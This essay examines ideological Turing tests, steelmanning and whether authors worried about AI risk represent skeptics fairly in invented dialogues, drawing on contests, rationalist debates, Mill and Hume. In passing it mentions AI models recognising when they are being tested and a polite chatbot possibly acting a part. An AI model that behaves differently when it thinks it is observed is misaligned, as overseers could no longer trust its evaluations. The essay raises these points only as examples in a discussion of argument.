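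Being close friends did not clearly favour either side. The impersonator won every round in the closest group, but the questioner won every round in the next two closest. Close friends are better at both spotting a fake and producing one. The players discussed questions such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, and the rules discouraged personal questions, so the impersonators had to imitate a person's manner but rarely their opinions. Someone writing lines for a real skeptic could capture the skeptic's manner well and still get their reasons wrong.

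### Attempts that touch on AI risk

Members of LessWrong groups in Tel Aviv and Jerusalem have played the test as a party game, with rules described in *Ideological Turing Test* (Joshua Fox, 2018). A volunteer chooses a topic, takes twenty seconds to prepare, speaks for ninety seconds in favour and then does the same against it. The audience votes on whether each speech was convincing and on what the speaker really thinks. Suggested topics included "AI Foom", the idea that an AI could improve itself to overwhelming ability in a very short time. Fox gives no vote counts, so readers can't tell from his account how well anyone did on this subject.

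Fox found that when the audience doesn't know a speaker's opinion on a topic, the topic is usually less controversial and so less interesting. Most well-known writers on AI risk would have the opposite problem, because the audience would already know their opinions. The players also disagreed about the goal. Fox thought most people on LessWrong would rather give well-reasoned arguments, but Fox preferred to simulate a true believer, including the bad arguments. On post-modernism, for example, a speaker giving well-reasoned arguments would explain how people's agendas shape what they take to be true, while a speaker simulating a believer would "mix in some babble".

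Liron Shapira, who expects AI doom and hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, played the economist Robin Hanson before debating him. This is the only known case in which someone worried about AI played a particular skeptic. Listeners knew who was speaking, so the exercise could not produce a detection rate. But because the real Hanson spoke afterwards, readers can directly compare the arguments Shapira gave "Hanson" with those Hanson made.

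In such a comparison, omitting a central argument would be stronger evidence of a mistake than adding one. Hanson has long argued that AI will probably improve gradually, through many advances across many organisations, and that one system is unlikely to leap ahead of everyone else. An impersonation that left this out would have missed the centre of his view. An argument that only the invented Hanson made could still be one the real Hanson holds, because a debater mostly answers what the other person raises. Shapira was that other person, and he may have steered the debate towards points he had prepared for when rehearsing against his own version of Hanson.

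### Who passes, and how often?

The written contests suggest that an outsider who prepares has a fair chance of convincing most of the people who hold a view that they share it. Half of the clearly identified impostors did so in Libresco's first Christian round, and nearly all the impostors passed in the vegetarianism test. Entrants in those tests wrote a few paragraphs, so the results don't show how much harder Caplan's hour of questions would be.

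Some evidence suggests that familiarity with the other side helps people pass such tests. In Collins and Evans's experiments, colour-blind people were much better at passing as people with normal colour vision than the reverse. Colour-blind people hear others talk about colour all their lives, while people with normal vision rarely hear anyone talk about being colour-blind.

A similar explanation may account for a well-known result about politics. For *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* (2012), Jesse Graham, Brian Nosek and Jonathan Haidt had 2,212 Americans answer a questionnaire about moral concerns, either as themselves or as a typical liberal or conservative would. People of all political views exaggerated the differences between the two sides, and liberals were the least accurate about both sides. Caplan's supporters could cite this result against Krugman, and some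 of them explain it by the prominence of liberal views in universities and the media.

Predicting a questionnaire answer is much easier than arguing a case, though. Someone might know that conservatives care more about loyalty than liberals do without knowing how a conservative would defend it. The study also asked about typical members of each side, whereas Krugman and Caplan were disagreeing about people who argue for a living.

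Brand and colleagues, however, found that people who said they often read about a topic, or often discussed it with opponents, were no more likely to write reasons that the other side accepted. On veganism, they were less likely to, by the absolute mark. The participants reported their own habits, and much of what they read may have been written by their own side. That possibility should concern an author who has spent years reading about AI risk, mostly in work by people who are also worried about it.

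All of these findings come from small or unusual groups. Libresco's contest had 93 voters, so the margin of error on one entry's score is about ten percentage points, which is tolerable. But the round had only six clearly identified impostors, three of whom convinced most Christian readers. If we treat the six as a random sample of atheists, that result is compatible with anywhere from 12% to 88% of atheists being able to do the same. Narrowing that range would require more impostors rather than more voters.

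The entrants were not a random sample either. People who enter a contest like this tend to be interested in the other side and to think they might do well. Judges select themselves too. One LessWrong reader described seeing a similar test, agonising over a couple of entries and giving up. The entrants were also trying to pass, and readers were trying to catch them. Someone writing a dialogue has no such incentive to get the skeptic right, and may do worse than these volunteers.

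## What does steelmanning ask for, and why did some rationalists reject it?

Steelmanning a view means making the best case for it, even if none of its holders has made that case. For several years this was standard advice among the rationalists, a community formed around LessWrong and related blogs to study how to reason better. By 2017 Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, was advising them against it.

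### From a piece of advice to a word

The advice to steelman is older than the word "steelmanning". In 2008 Steven Kaas, who blogged as Black Belt Bayesian, wrote that people who want to be on the right side of a dispute will refute their opponents' arguments, while people who want to produce truth will fix those arguments for them. He added that to win, you must fight both the opponent's argument and "the most horrible thing that can be constructed from its corpse". Refuting a bad argument for a claim doesn't show that the claim is false, because somebody may have a better argument for it.

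In the LessWrong post *Better Disagreement* (2011), Luke Muehlhauser added the advice as an eighth level above the essayist Paul Graham's seven levels of disagreement, which run from name-calling to refuting an opponent's central point. The eighth level, taken from Kaas, is to improve the opponent's argument and then refute its central point. His example was the atheist philosopher Wielenberg, who repaired Richard Dawkins's main argument against the existence of God and then showed that even the repaired version failed. In a footnote, Muehlhauser noted that people sometimes call the improved version a "steel man".

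Word Spy cites an earlier use of *steel man*, a 2003 joke on a skeptics' forum about a straw man so big and strong that he would soon turn into a steel one. It quotes a December 2012 blog post by Chana Messinger for "steelmanning", but the verb is a little older. *6 Tips for Productive Arguments*, which a LessWrong commenter linked to in May 2012, tells readers to steel man their fellow arguers. It also gives a reason that Kaas had not. A clever person can be wrong, and if they talk everyone else into their mistake, the argument was worse than useless. It therefore advises anyone who might be the cleverest person present to "play for all sides".

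Muehlhauser's readers raised most of the later objections straight away. One compared steelmanning to a fight in which A sends out Goliath, and B calls Goliath's sword a little wimpy and hands him a bazooka. A would feel insulted and have no reason to trust the bazooka. Another thought it should be extremely hard to improve an argument that a smart person had considered carefully, and that anyone who could do so consistently would never need other people to argue with. The same reader saw little point in announcing a steelman he could refute, since "a dead steel man is as dead as a dead straw man". If he could not refute it, he thought he ought to say so.

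### The reaction

In 2016 Ozy Brennan, the blogger who had run the contest about social justice, published "Against Steelmanning". Brendan Mooney describes the post's example of a Marxist and a liberal in a comment on JP Addison's *In favor of steelmanning* (2023). According to Mooney, people who recast someone else's argument in the form they find strongest can lose its most important insight. For instance, a liberal might turn a Marxist's complaint about employers into a case for better labour laws and drop the part about who owns the factories.

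Yudkowsky supported Brennan in a comment, which Rob Bensinger later reprinted in *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche*. He wrote that the ideological Turing test is a tool of understanding and communication, and that steelmanning is not. He thought steelmanning was mainly useful in cases like that of someone who has met only a garbled popular version of quantum mechanics, and who should try to imagine what a competent physicist might mean before dismissing it. Treating a conversation partner this way suggests you think they are as hapless as the garbled version. He did not object to openly telling someone that you reject their reason for believing X but will grant X for a different reason, and asking whether that is enough to move on. They may say no, because the exact reason matters later in their argument.

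Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who later replied to an invented speaker named after the organization, wrote in 2017 that he tried to avoid both steelmanning and straw-manning. He preferred to find and address the premises that mattered most to a person's biggest decisions. He said steelmanned versions of his own arguments "rarely resemble my actual views". The same year, Yudkowsky reminded people in a private Facebook thread that he and Karnofsky were both on record against steelmanning people. The idea was only then reaching a wider public. Conor Friedersdorf introduced the term to readers of the *Atlantic* in 2017, according to the Mercatus Center's *Now More Than Ever, We Need Steel-Manning*.

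Zack Davis, who wrote *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* in reply to Bensinger, later complained that the community had reversed itself. He wrote that in 2008 people recommended fixing an opponent's arguments because it produced truth, but by 2017 they were calling the practice bad because "Eliezer and Holden" had said so. This is a little unfair to Yudkowsky, whose Facebook comment gave reasons.

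### The case against

Bensinger calls steelmanning a useful niche skill, and objects to making it a standard part of arguing. His reasons and Yudkowsky's fit together roughly as follows:

1. What a person believes, and why, is a question of fact, and people who are arguing usually need to know the answer.
2. A steelman replaces the person's belief with one that the steelmanner finds more plausible.
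3. The replacement hides the person's mistakes.
4. The replacement is often weaker than the original, because the improver lacks knowledge that the holder has.
5. People who disagree should therefore usually try to describe each other's actual views and argue about those.

Bensinger thinks steelmanning tempts people to treat the factual question "What does she believe?" as a game in which they share out points so that everyone ends up with a respectable view. He calls simply trying to get someone's view right "fleshmanning". Davis agrees that what someone believes is a matter of fact but says he usually doesn't need to know it, and most of his reply follows from that.

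A steelman replaces the original belief almost by definition, since an unaltered argument would just be a restatement. The harm depends partly on whether the steelmanner admits this. Addison suggests thinking of a steelman as "fanfiction of your idea" and telling the other person so. Messinger liked the phrase because it weakens the implied boast that I can state your views better than you can. But an honest label does not resolve Karnofsky's complaint that he has to spend his time discussing an argument he never made. Edward Clint, in Skeptic Ink's *Against Steelmanning*, asks why the other person needs to be there at all if the steelmanner chooses which argument to answer.

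The economist David Henderson described on Econlib in 2021 how steelmanning can get in the way of correcting a mistake. An audience member at one of his talks made a weak argument against a deregulation proposal. Henderson began to explain what was wrong with it while the man listened and nodded. Then a friend of Henderson's interrupted to say that there were better arguments and he should address those. The man seemed to lose interest. Henderson believes this harmed the man's intellectual growth, though he says he can't prove it. He also worries that people given a better argument may adopt it only because it supports what they already wanted.

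A group can make a similar mistake when it discusses someone it admires. *Strawmen, steelmen, and mithrilmen* describes effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good) struggling to find a plausible reason for a view they have heard someone express. Some accept the view anyway, without understanding the reasons for it.

Steelmanning need not hide an argument's mistakes if the critic points them out first. One of Muehlhauser's commenters said that good academic philosophers first show that an argument fails as stated, then suggest a repair, and then refute the repaired version, whereas Henderson's friend skipped the first step.

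The most interesting of the five claims is that the improved version of an argument is often weaker than the original. If true, this means steelmanning fails by its own standard. Yudkowsky wrote that steelmanning "usually ends up as weakmanning by comparison". This can happen because people seldom state everything their view rests on. A nurse who says that a patient "doesn't look right" may be responding to a dozen signs that she could list if asked. An outsider who turns her remark into an argument about the patient's temperature makes it tidier but leaves out most of her evidence.

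Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. In the closest study, by Brand and colleagues, people rated opponents' reasons slightly below their own side's, but the researchers had asked for reasons an opponent might give, not the best ones available. By contrast, Caplan, who studies public opinion, reports in *The Straw Man Straw Man* (2015) that very bad arguments are very popular, and an outsider could easily improve on many of those. Yudkowsky's "usually" is probably right about specialists and people who have thought hard about a question, but wrong about most others.

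### A worked example

Henderson illustrates his objection with someone who says that raising the minimum wage will benefit people who earn less than the new minimum and have no downsides for them. An accurate restatement would contain only those two claims. Henderson answers that some of the least skilled workers will lose their jobs.

He mentions that the person could have used a more sophisticated argument, based on monopsony, but he deliberately does not supply it. A monopsonist is an employer that faces little competition for workers. To hire one more person, it has to offer a higher wage and then pay that wage to all its workers.

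Suppose each worker at a factory produces $16 worth of goods an hour, and the factory can attract n workers only by paying each of them 6 + n dollars an hour.

| Workers | Hourly wage | Total hourly wages | Added by the last worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $10 | $40 | $13 |
| 5 | $11 | $55 | $15 |
| 6 | $12 | $72 | $17 |

The owner stops at five workers, because a sixth would add $17 to the wage bill and only $16 to output. Now the government sets a minimum wage of $13. Seven people are willing to work for that, and each costs less than they produce, so the owner hires all seven. Pay and employment have both gone up. With a minimum of $17, however, every worker would cost more than they produce and the owner would hire nobody.

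This steelman is much harder to answer than the original. Henderson's point about lost jobs doesn't apply to the $13 minimum, so he would have to argue that such employers are rare or that real minimum wages are set too high for the effect to appear. But the steelman describes the person's view poorly. They never mentioned the power of employers, and they said that a rise has no downsides, whereas in the steelman a large enough rise makes everyone lose their jobs. Bensinger recommends looking for cases like this, where the steelman implies that the original claim is false, because they make it obvious that strengthening a view and describing it are separate tasks.

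Henderson should answer what this person said if he wants to help them see a mistake. But refuting them tells him very little about whether the government should raise the minimum wage. To work that out, he needs to consider the argument about monopsony, whether or not anyone has made it.

### The case for

Davis writes that the ideological Turing test measures how well you can model someone else's model of the world, and that he would usually rather model the world itself. He admits that he could not pass as a believer in Islam or in extrasensory perception. He regards this as a real gap in his understanding, but he has strong reasons to reject both beliefs and not enough time to fill the gap. He also does not want other people to have to pass as him before they criticise his ideas, since that would make it harder for them to point out flaws.

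He argues that he learns nothing from rebutting a faulty objection to one of his ideas, but learns something important if he repairs the objection and it then exposes a weakness in the idea. A person who cared only about having accurate beliefs would therefore repair other people's criticisms out of self-interest, and would be pleased when others repaired his.

Davis compares this to programming. When a colleague suggests a change to his code, he often accepts it with alterations of his own, and programmers do this so routinely that they have no name for it. But a programmer can run the altered code to see whether it works. One of Muehlhauser's commenters noted that mathematicians can also improve each other's failed arguments without causing offence, but called mathematics a special case because it is clear there which arguments work. Arguments about politics or the future of AI can't be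 checked this way, so someone who "improves" one may only have moved it closer to what he already believed. Davis concedes that people who think they are steelmanning sometimes produce something worse than the original. He calls trying the ideological Turing test first "a crucial remedy" for them, though he thinks that anyone who needs it regularly should find better people to argue with.

A commenter on Henderson's post, Phil H, objected that steelmanning cannot change your mind, because if you could construct an argument good enough to persuade you, you would already have done so and changed your view. Davis has an answer. He often fails to find better code on his own, but when a colleague who knows things he doesn't suggests a flawed change, he can see how to fix it. A faulty criticism can likewise supply a missing piece of an argument. This seems right, but it makes steelmanning depend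 on careful listening. Davis would not have thought of the useful piece himself, so it is also the piece he is most likely to misunderstand or edit out.

Addison's defence begins with the usual definition of a steelman as the strongest possible version of a view. Addison says the steelmanner decides which version is strongest, because they are the one trying to learn. If the other person dislikes the result, the steelmanner may have more to learn from them but has not done anything wrong.

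In Addison's example, a friend suggests that Addison, who is sad and doesn't much like dogs, should get a dog. The friend talks about how joyful dogs are, which doesn't appeal to Addison, but also mentions that a dog lying nearby makes the house feel less empty. Addison focuses on the second remark and decides to get a cat. This is a good outcome that Addison might have missed by trying to reproduce the friend's enthusiasm. Still, the friend did mention the empty house, so an accurate restatement would have included it. The example shows the value of choosing freely among someone's reasons after hearing them all. Addison also admits to often stopping at a steelman because passing an ideological Turing test is harder, and suspects that the extra effort might bring more knowledge overall.

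Lawyers have a more practical reason to look for the best opposing case. Reason's *"Steelmanning" and Interpretive Charity* describes teaching law students to understand the strongest arguments against their own position. People tend to agree that this matters but then say that the strongest arguments against them are all bad, which may leave a lawyer unprepared for a better one in court.

### Charity and Rapoport's rules

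Philosophers teach a related norm called the principle of charity. As Clint explains it, when someone's words are ambiguous, you should choose the more reasonable reading. For example, "Nobody would build a dangerous AI" could mean that nobody would do so on purpose or that nobody would do so at all. A charitable listener assumes the first meaning because it is easier to defend. Charity applies only to ambiguous words, but steelmanning can also add arguments the speaker never made, such as that companies would be liable for the damage.

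Bensinger dislikes the word "charity" even more than "steelmanning". People use it to mean finding out what someone really thinks, strengthening what they said, or being friendly, and he argues that these goals often conflict. For example, the most accurate reading of a person may be unflattering. He has also noticed people using "You're being uncharitable" to escape criticism. Someone whose claim leads to an absurd conclusion can insist that the critic must have misread it, without explaining what else it meant.

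Some of the disagreement about steelmanning comes from a similar ambiguity. KevinDC, another commenter on Henderson's post, pointed out that people use the word both for interpreting every step of an argument as generously as its wording allows and for setting out the best case for a position, whoever made it. Henderson's complaints apply to swapping in a new argument during a conversation, but hardly apply to generous interpretation, which is close to the principle of charity.

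Dennett's rule about restating a view so well that its holder is grateful is the first of four he credits to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. The critic should next list any points of agreement, especially unusual ones, then mention anything she has learned from the other person, and only then criticise. Moderate Party's *The "Steel Man" Argument* presents these as the rules of steelmanning, while Tweet (2016), in *Direct Dialog on Religion*, places these rules and steelmanning "in the same ballpark".

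Rapoport's rules differ from steelmanning in that they require the critic to put the other person's argument well, but don't require her to supply a new one. If Henderson had offered the argument about monopsony, the other person might have wished they had thought of the argument itself, rather than of a better way to put their own. On this point the rules are closer to Bensinger's advice than to Kaas's, although Davis could welcome the requirement to say what you have learned.

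### When strengthening an argument is unfair

Aikin and Casey, in their work on straw men, explain more clearly how improving an argument can do harm. Their example of the weak man in *Don't Feed The Trolls* is a critic of local food. A supporter has given several independent reasons for buying it, and the critic refutes the one about saving fuel, then dismisses the whole movement. Their example of the hollow man is a 2012 column in which Peggy Noonan wrote, without naming anyone, that "some left-wing men" think their support for abortion rights entitles them to insult women in public life.

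They add the iron man to these. One speaker makes an argument that cannot be defended, and another replaces it with one that can, often for the benefit of an audience. They think this is frequently good, since the truth is most likely to emerge against a strong opponent. In one of their examples, a professor does this for a student who objects clumsily to the philosopher John Rawls's idea of choosing the rules of a society without knowing who you will be in it. The professor restates the objection as the claim that Rawls ignores how our social relations make us who we are. The student did not quite mean that, but he can see how to do better next time.

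Their main example of an unfair iron man concerns the Republican politician Eric Cantor. In a television interview, Lesley Stahl pointed out that Ronald Reagan had raised taxes, and Cantor wrongly denied it. A blogger then defended Cantor by arguing that tax rates were much lower at the end of Reagan's presidency than at the start. That claim is far easier to defend, but Stahl had not disputed it. By presenting it as Cantor's view, the blogger made a straw man of Stahl's argument, so she appeared to have her facts wrong when she had them right.

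Aikin and Casey conclude that strengthening an argument is a fallacy in any of four circumstances:

- The improved argument is clearly unlikely to be relevant or to succeed.
- Improving and answering it would take more time than people have, and they have more important things to discuss.
- Responding to this speaker would encourage more bad arguments.
- The improvement makes earlier critics look as if they had attacked a straw man.

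The last of these could easily arise in arguments about AI. Suppose a public figure says AI can't be dangerous because it has no body, and a critic replies that software can hire people and move money. A supporter then claims the speaker meant that factories and power stations get built slowly, which would limit how fast an AI could gain power. This is a better argument, but presenting it as the original one makes the critic seem to have missed the point, although she correctly answered what the speaker said. The supporter could avoid this unfairness by admitting that the argument is new.

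The other three criteria are easier to abuse. Applying the first requires judging that an argument will fail before anyone has worked it out properly, and people tend to think that about any view they reject. Someone who regards all skeptics of AI risk as trolls could use it to ignore them all. Aikin and Casey call the criteria rough. In the abstract of *Straw Men, Iron Men, and Argumentative Virtue* (2016), they present the difference between fair and unfair iron-manning as a way to find the limits of open-mindedness.

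### Positions and people

One reader of Davis's post suggested that steelmanning "is best for positions rather than for people". You need the strongest arguments for and against a claim, whoever thought of them, to find out whether it is true. But if you want to persuade someone or negotiate with them, you need to know what they think, and the ideological Turing test checks whether you do.

Most people in the dispute accept something like this. Bensinger recommends steelmen for brainstorming. Addison advises aiming for the ideological Turing test during a conversation and steelmanning afterwards, in private. Even Clint, who calls steelmanning an opponent unethical, thinks it is a fine exercise for someone writing without a particular opponent. Davis is a partial exception. He would be glad to have people repair his arguments to his face, but he agrees that the ideological Turing test can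 show whether two people are talking past each other. They still disagree about which tool people need more often, and nobody has offered more than personal experience as evidence.

Positions and people are harder to separate when a writer criticises a whole group. The philosopher Michael Huemer advises readers to address the strongest arguments for opposing views and to state those views as their holders would. Caplan replied on Econlib in 2021 that you cannot do both if almost all of your opponents rely on weak arguments. He criticises the popular arguments first and then the steelmanned position. In his 2015 post, he wrote that it is fair to criticise a movement's ordinary members for a foolish argument that most of them make, but that it is straw-manning to attribute that argument to the movement's best thinkers if they reject it. A writer who follows Caplan's practice therefore has to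 tell readers which arguments come from ordinary members, which from the best thinkers, and which she made up herself.

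## Can these standards be applied to a character?

A character in a dialogue answers only the questions its author wrote, whereas Caplan's impostor has to answer an hour of questions from people who want to catch him. The character also can't complain about being steelmanned badly, as Karnofsky could.

A printed skeptic can therefore take only the easiest form of the ideological Turing test, the short written statement. Nearly all the impostors in the LessWrong vegetarianism test passed in that form, so a pass by a character is weak evidence that its author understands skeptics. A failure is more informative, because the author had plenty of time, could look things up, and chose every topic. If real skeptics still think the character doesn't sound like them, the author has probably misunderstood them, although some may just be annoyed that their side lost.

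Steelmanning is easier when the skeptic is invented. Most complaints about it concern a live person, such as the man at Henderson's talk who lost interest when someone else improved his argument. A composite character has no feelings to hurt, so an author can strengthen its case freely. The complaints apply again when the character has a real person's name, because readers will think the improved argument is that person's.

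The author also chooses the objections and their order. Suppose a skeptic agrees in her second line that companies will one day build AI far more capable than humans, then spends ten pages asking whether they can control it. Bengio and colleagues describe some experts who think AI will never have the necessary abilities. Those experts would have disagreed with the second line, so nothing the skeptic says after it represents their view.

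Finally, the author decides when the skeptic gives up. The philosopher Timothy Williamson calls philosophical dialogues in which one side admits being wrong "peculiarly unrealistic", since someone who is losing can always keep talking. He makes this point in *Strangers on a Train*, an essay in The Philosophers' Magazine about writing his own dialogue, *Tetralogue*. None of the four characters in *Tetralogue* gives up a core belief. Some of those beliefs may still have been refuted, because people can lose an argument without admitting it even to themselves. Williamson leaves readers to decide which ones were, whereas an author who makes a character concede decides for them.

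### Whom does the character speak for?

Any verdict on a character depends on which skeptics it is compared with. A naive skeptic might say, "A computer only does what its programmers tell it, so it could attack us only if somebody programmed it to." Many people who comment under news stories would recognise this as their own view, so the character passes as a typical commenter. It fails as a published critic, since Kraus, who stresses that engineers cannot determine a model's behaviour by inspecting its weights, would not recognise the view as Kraus's own.

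Suppose 70% of commenters accept the line as something one of them might say, but only 5% of published critics do. About 67% of a panel of 95 commenters and 5 critics would accept it, compared with 37.5% of a panel with equal numbers of each. The overall score therefore means little unless we know who voted.

An author who uses a composite character can tell critics that it represents only ordinary people, while claiming to everyone else that he has answered "the skeptics".

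Caplan's rule of comparing intellectuals with intellectuals makes sense inside a dialogue too. If the worried character has read the technical literature and the skeptic is a stranger at a party, the skeptic's defeat may show only that the worried character had read more. A less worried author would have the same problem if he wrote a dialogue in which an economist calms a teenager afraid of killer robots.

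### Recognisable, strong, both or neither

A character can be recognisable to real skeptics without having a strong argument, and vice versa. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | Strong | Weak |
|---|---|---|
| **Recognisable** | "AI has improved through many small advances at many organisations. No single system is likely to get so far ahead that the others, and the people who run them, can't stop it." | "This is the plot of *The Terminator*. It's only a film." |
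| **Not recognisable** | "You say nobody knows how to give an AI the goals they want. Then an AI can't be sure of the goals of a more capable successor either. If it cares about its own goals, it has the same reason to hold back that we do." | "AI companies have never made a mistake, so they won't make one now." |

The argument about many small advances is close to Hanson's. Refuting it gives people who rely on it a reason to change their minds, but refuting the remark about *The Terminator* shows only that a common dismissal is bad and doesn't address any other reason for skepticism.

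The argument about successors grants that alignment is extremely hard. Many skeptics doubt that, so few would make the argument themselves. The worried character might reply that a more capable system could solve a problem that we couldn't, or that competition from other systems could force it to take the risk. If the reply works, the author has learned something about whether AI is dangerous, but she still can't say that the skeptics are wrong. The line about companies that never make mistakes is a hollow man, so refuting it teaches an author nothing about AI or about skeptics.

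A little probability theory shows why the strength of the objection matters:

odds of danger after the answer = odds before × P(author can answer if AI is dangerous) / P(author can answer if it isn't).

Any competent author can answer "It's only a film", so a convincing answer is almost certain whether or not AI is dangerous, and it should not change anyone's mind about the danger. Williamson makes the same point with tennis, where a match against an untalented amateur would not show how good Roger Federer is. But suppose an author could convincingly answer the argument about many small advances 90% of the time if AI is dangerous, and only 45% of the time if it isn't. A convincing answer would then double the odds of danger, so a reader who had put the probability at 50% should raise it to 67%. These figures are only illustrative, and a gifted writer can make bad answers look convincing,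 which raises the 45% and weakens the evidence.

### Does a lesson for beginners need the best critics?

Some authors might say they are correcting a common mistake and so owe nothing to the best critics. One such mistake is reasoning about AI from fiction. In the 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky writes that when he tries to introduce the subject of advanced AI, more than half the time the first thing he hears about is *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. A dialogue about that confusion could help many people. A more sophisticated skeptic would not help them, because they had never thought of the sophisticated objection.

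This argument seems right, provided the author doesn't imply that skeptics have nothing better to say. One line in which somebody mentions that better-informed skeptics have other reasons would often prevent that.

The author also needs to know that the mistake is still common, because people who use chatbots every day may make different mistakes from the people Yudkowsky was talking to in 2007.

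Williamson's *Tetralogue* begins with Bob, who blames his neighbour's witchcraft for the collapse of his garden wall, and Sarah, who expects a scientific explanation. Williamson had a good reason to choose an opponent most of his readers would reject. He mainly wanted them to think about whether one of the two must be right and the other wrong, and he worried that a more evenly matched dispute would distract them from that question. He still gave Bob serious arguments, drawing on the defence of witchcraft given by the Azande of Central Africa, which he calls reasonable and resourceful.

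### The missing reply

A character can state every objection accurately and still misrepresent the other side if the author leaves out what a real opponent would say next. The Azande, for example, blamed witchcraft when a granary collapsed on someone. A careless author might have one character give this explanation, have another point out that termites had eaten through the supports, and end the scene. Both lines would be accurate, but the scene would omit the Azande's reply. They readily agreed about the termites and wanted to know what besides witchcraft could explain why the granary fell exactly when someone was there.

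Suppose an invented skeptic says that today's chatbots are helpful and polite, and the worried character answers that an actor can play a polite part. If the skeptic falls silent, the point looks settled. A real skeptic might well ask what would count as evidence that a model is safe if good behaviour does not. If the dialogue included this hard question, the characters could go on to discuss whether engineers can check a model's aims by examining its internal workings.

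Readers who apply either standard one line at a time will miss the omission. Brand and colleagues had people rate single reasons, and the skeptic who falls silent could get full marks by that method. An author could also steelman each objection and still give the worried character the last word on all of them.

Authors are likely to end a dialogue in the wrong place. According to Williamson, continuing a dialogue is not so hard, because once one character has spoken, you imagine what you would say in the others' place. But an author worried about AI risk already finds the worried character's answer convincing. When she imagines the skeptic's reply, she may think of nothing and conclude that there is nothing to say.

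Omitting a skeptic's reply is unfair if real opponents regularly give it and it would change which side seemed to be winning. The author doesn't have to defeat such a reply. She can let the skeptic make it and end the dialogue there. Someone could object that any dialogue that ends must leave a reply out, since every reply invites another, but some omissions matter much more than others.

### Must opponents believe what they argue?

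John Stuart Mill offers a reason to reject invented skeptics altogether. In *On Liberty* (1859), he contrasts geometry, where all the argument is on one side, with subjects such as politics and religion, where the truth depends on a balance between two sets of reasons. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. On a disputed subject, people who cannot answer the reasons against their opinion have no ground for preferring it.
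2. To answer those reasons properly, they must know them in their most persuasive form.
3. Their own teachers will not present them in that form. They have to hear them "from persons who actually believe them" and who defend them in earnest.

A dialogue by an author worried about AI risk is almost exactly what Mill warns against, since it gives the teacher's version of the opposing case along with the refutations. Mill also asks how anyone can know that an answer is satisfactory if the objectors get no chance to show that it isn't. Real skeptics get no such chance in these dialogues, because the author writes the skeptic's replies.

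Yet the same paragraph ends by recommending invented opponents. If an important truth has no opponents, Mill writes, "it is indispensable to imagine them" and to supply them with the strongest arguments that a skilful devil's advocate could find. A few pages later he praises Plato's dialogues, although Plato wrote all the parts, and complains that modern education has nothing to replace them. The passages are consistent if Mill saw invented opponents as a substitute for real ones. He calls it worse than absurd to do without real opponents when they offer themselves. Many skeptics of AI risk publish their views, so on his view an author has little excuse for giving readers only an invented one.

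Mill admired Plato's dialogues for showing people who had picked up a common opinion that they did not understand it. Few dialogues about AI risk attempt this. For readers who already worry about AI, the equivalent would be a skeptic who exposed the gaps in those readers' reasons for worrying.

Mill's assumption that believers make the best case for their beliefs is doubtful. When Libresco was still an atheist, she convinced more Christian readers than any of the real Christians did. David Hume had a similar experience when he wrote *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, in which the skeptic Philo argues with Cleanthes, who thinks the order in nature points to a designer. In a 1751 letter described in *Hume, Religion, Literary Form* (2014), Hume told his friend Gilbert Elliot that he wanted to avoid the "vulgar Error" of giving his adversary nothing but nonsense to say. He asked Elliot,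 who did not share his irreligious views, for material to strengthen Cleanthes's side. According to the editor's note to Hume's *Letters to Gilbert Elliot (extracts)*, Elliot only echoed what Cleanthes already said in Part 3.

This is a single case, and another believer might have had more to offer. Hume admitted that his leaning towards the skeptical side had crept in against his will. Believers also want their side to win, so they will keep looking for a reply after even a fair-minded author has stopped. Mill's argument is therefore a good reason not to rely on invented skeptics alone, though it does not rule them out.

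### Evidence from invented events

Whoever writes a dialogue can also decide what happens in it. In his 2007 essay, Yudkowsky calls generalising from fictional evidence a fallacy. He describes people who hear "Suppose we build a very smart AI" and answer, "But didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?" They don't believe the film is true, he says, but they reason from it as though it were a case from history.

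He argues that even careful science fiction is a poor forecast, because a forecaster can assign probabilities to many outcomes while a storyteller has to pick one. He illustrates this with a parody in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%.

Yudkowsky also explains why it is a mistake to start from a film and ask whether it will come true. Each "bit" of evidence halves the number of remaining possibilities. If a scenario as detailed as *The Matrix* is one of 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely possibilities, it takes 98 bits of evidence to narrow the list to four, and only two more to narrow it to one. Someone who starts by asking about *The Matrix* has skipped nearly all of this narrowing. Someone writing a dialogue does some of it out of the reader's sight when she picks a few objections from all those that skeptics make. Yudkowsky's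 remark that controlling the terms of a debate is very nearly controlling its outcome was a complaint about Hollywood scriptwriters, but it applies just as well to people who write invented skeptics.

If the machine in a dialogue turns on its makers, that isn't evidence that a real one would. Nor is a character who goes quiet and then admits defeat evidence of how real skeptics respond to the argument. But readers can still assess the arguments themselves. If a character mentions that AI models can now often recognise tests, readers can check this even though the speaker is invented.

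Yudkowsky admits making the mistake himself. Someone had used a character in a Vernor Vinge novel to argue about whether connecting brains to computers would make people much more intelligent. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was arguing about a person who never existed.

A novel's plot doesn't reliably show what its author expects. Ken MacLeod's *The Cassini Division* includes a singularity, a transformation of the world by superhuman intelligence. But in Velcro City Tourist Board's *Science fiction and politics* (2007), MacLeod said he suspected that human-level AI was much harder than people supposed, and added that it had been twenty years away for as long as he could remember.

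### Ken MacLeod's libertarians

MacLeod is also the novelist whom Stoddard praised on Econlib for his convincing libertarians. Stoddard mentioned two Prometheus Awards, but the Libertarian Futurist Society's *Prometheus Awards* page lists three, all for Best Novel: *The Star Fraction* in 1996, *The Stone Canal* in 1998 and *Learning the World* in 2006. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Prometheus Award* entry lists the same three.

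The awards do not amount to a pass, because the judges were not trying to answer that question. Raymond (2025), one of the twelve judges, explains his criteria in *Awards standards series*. A novel must have some positive libertarian content. He then considers whether it is good science fiction, how original it is, whether it argues persuasively for libertarianism, and how well written it is, with extra credit for keeping up the traditions of the genre. Other judges weigh these things differently, and he was writing long after MacLeod's wins, but his criteria do not include whether a character could pass for a real libertarian. A book can win one of the society's prizes without such a character. George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* entered its Hall of Fame in 1984, though nobody in that novel makes the case for free markets.

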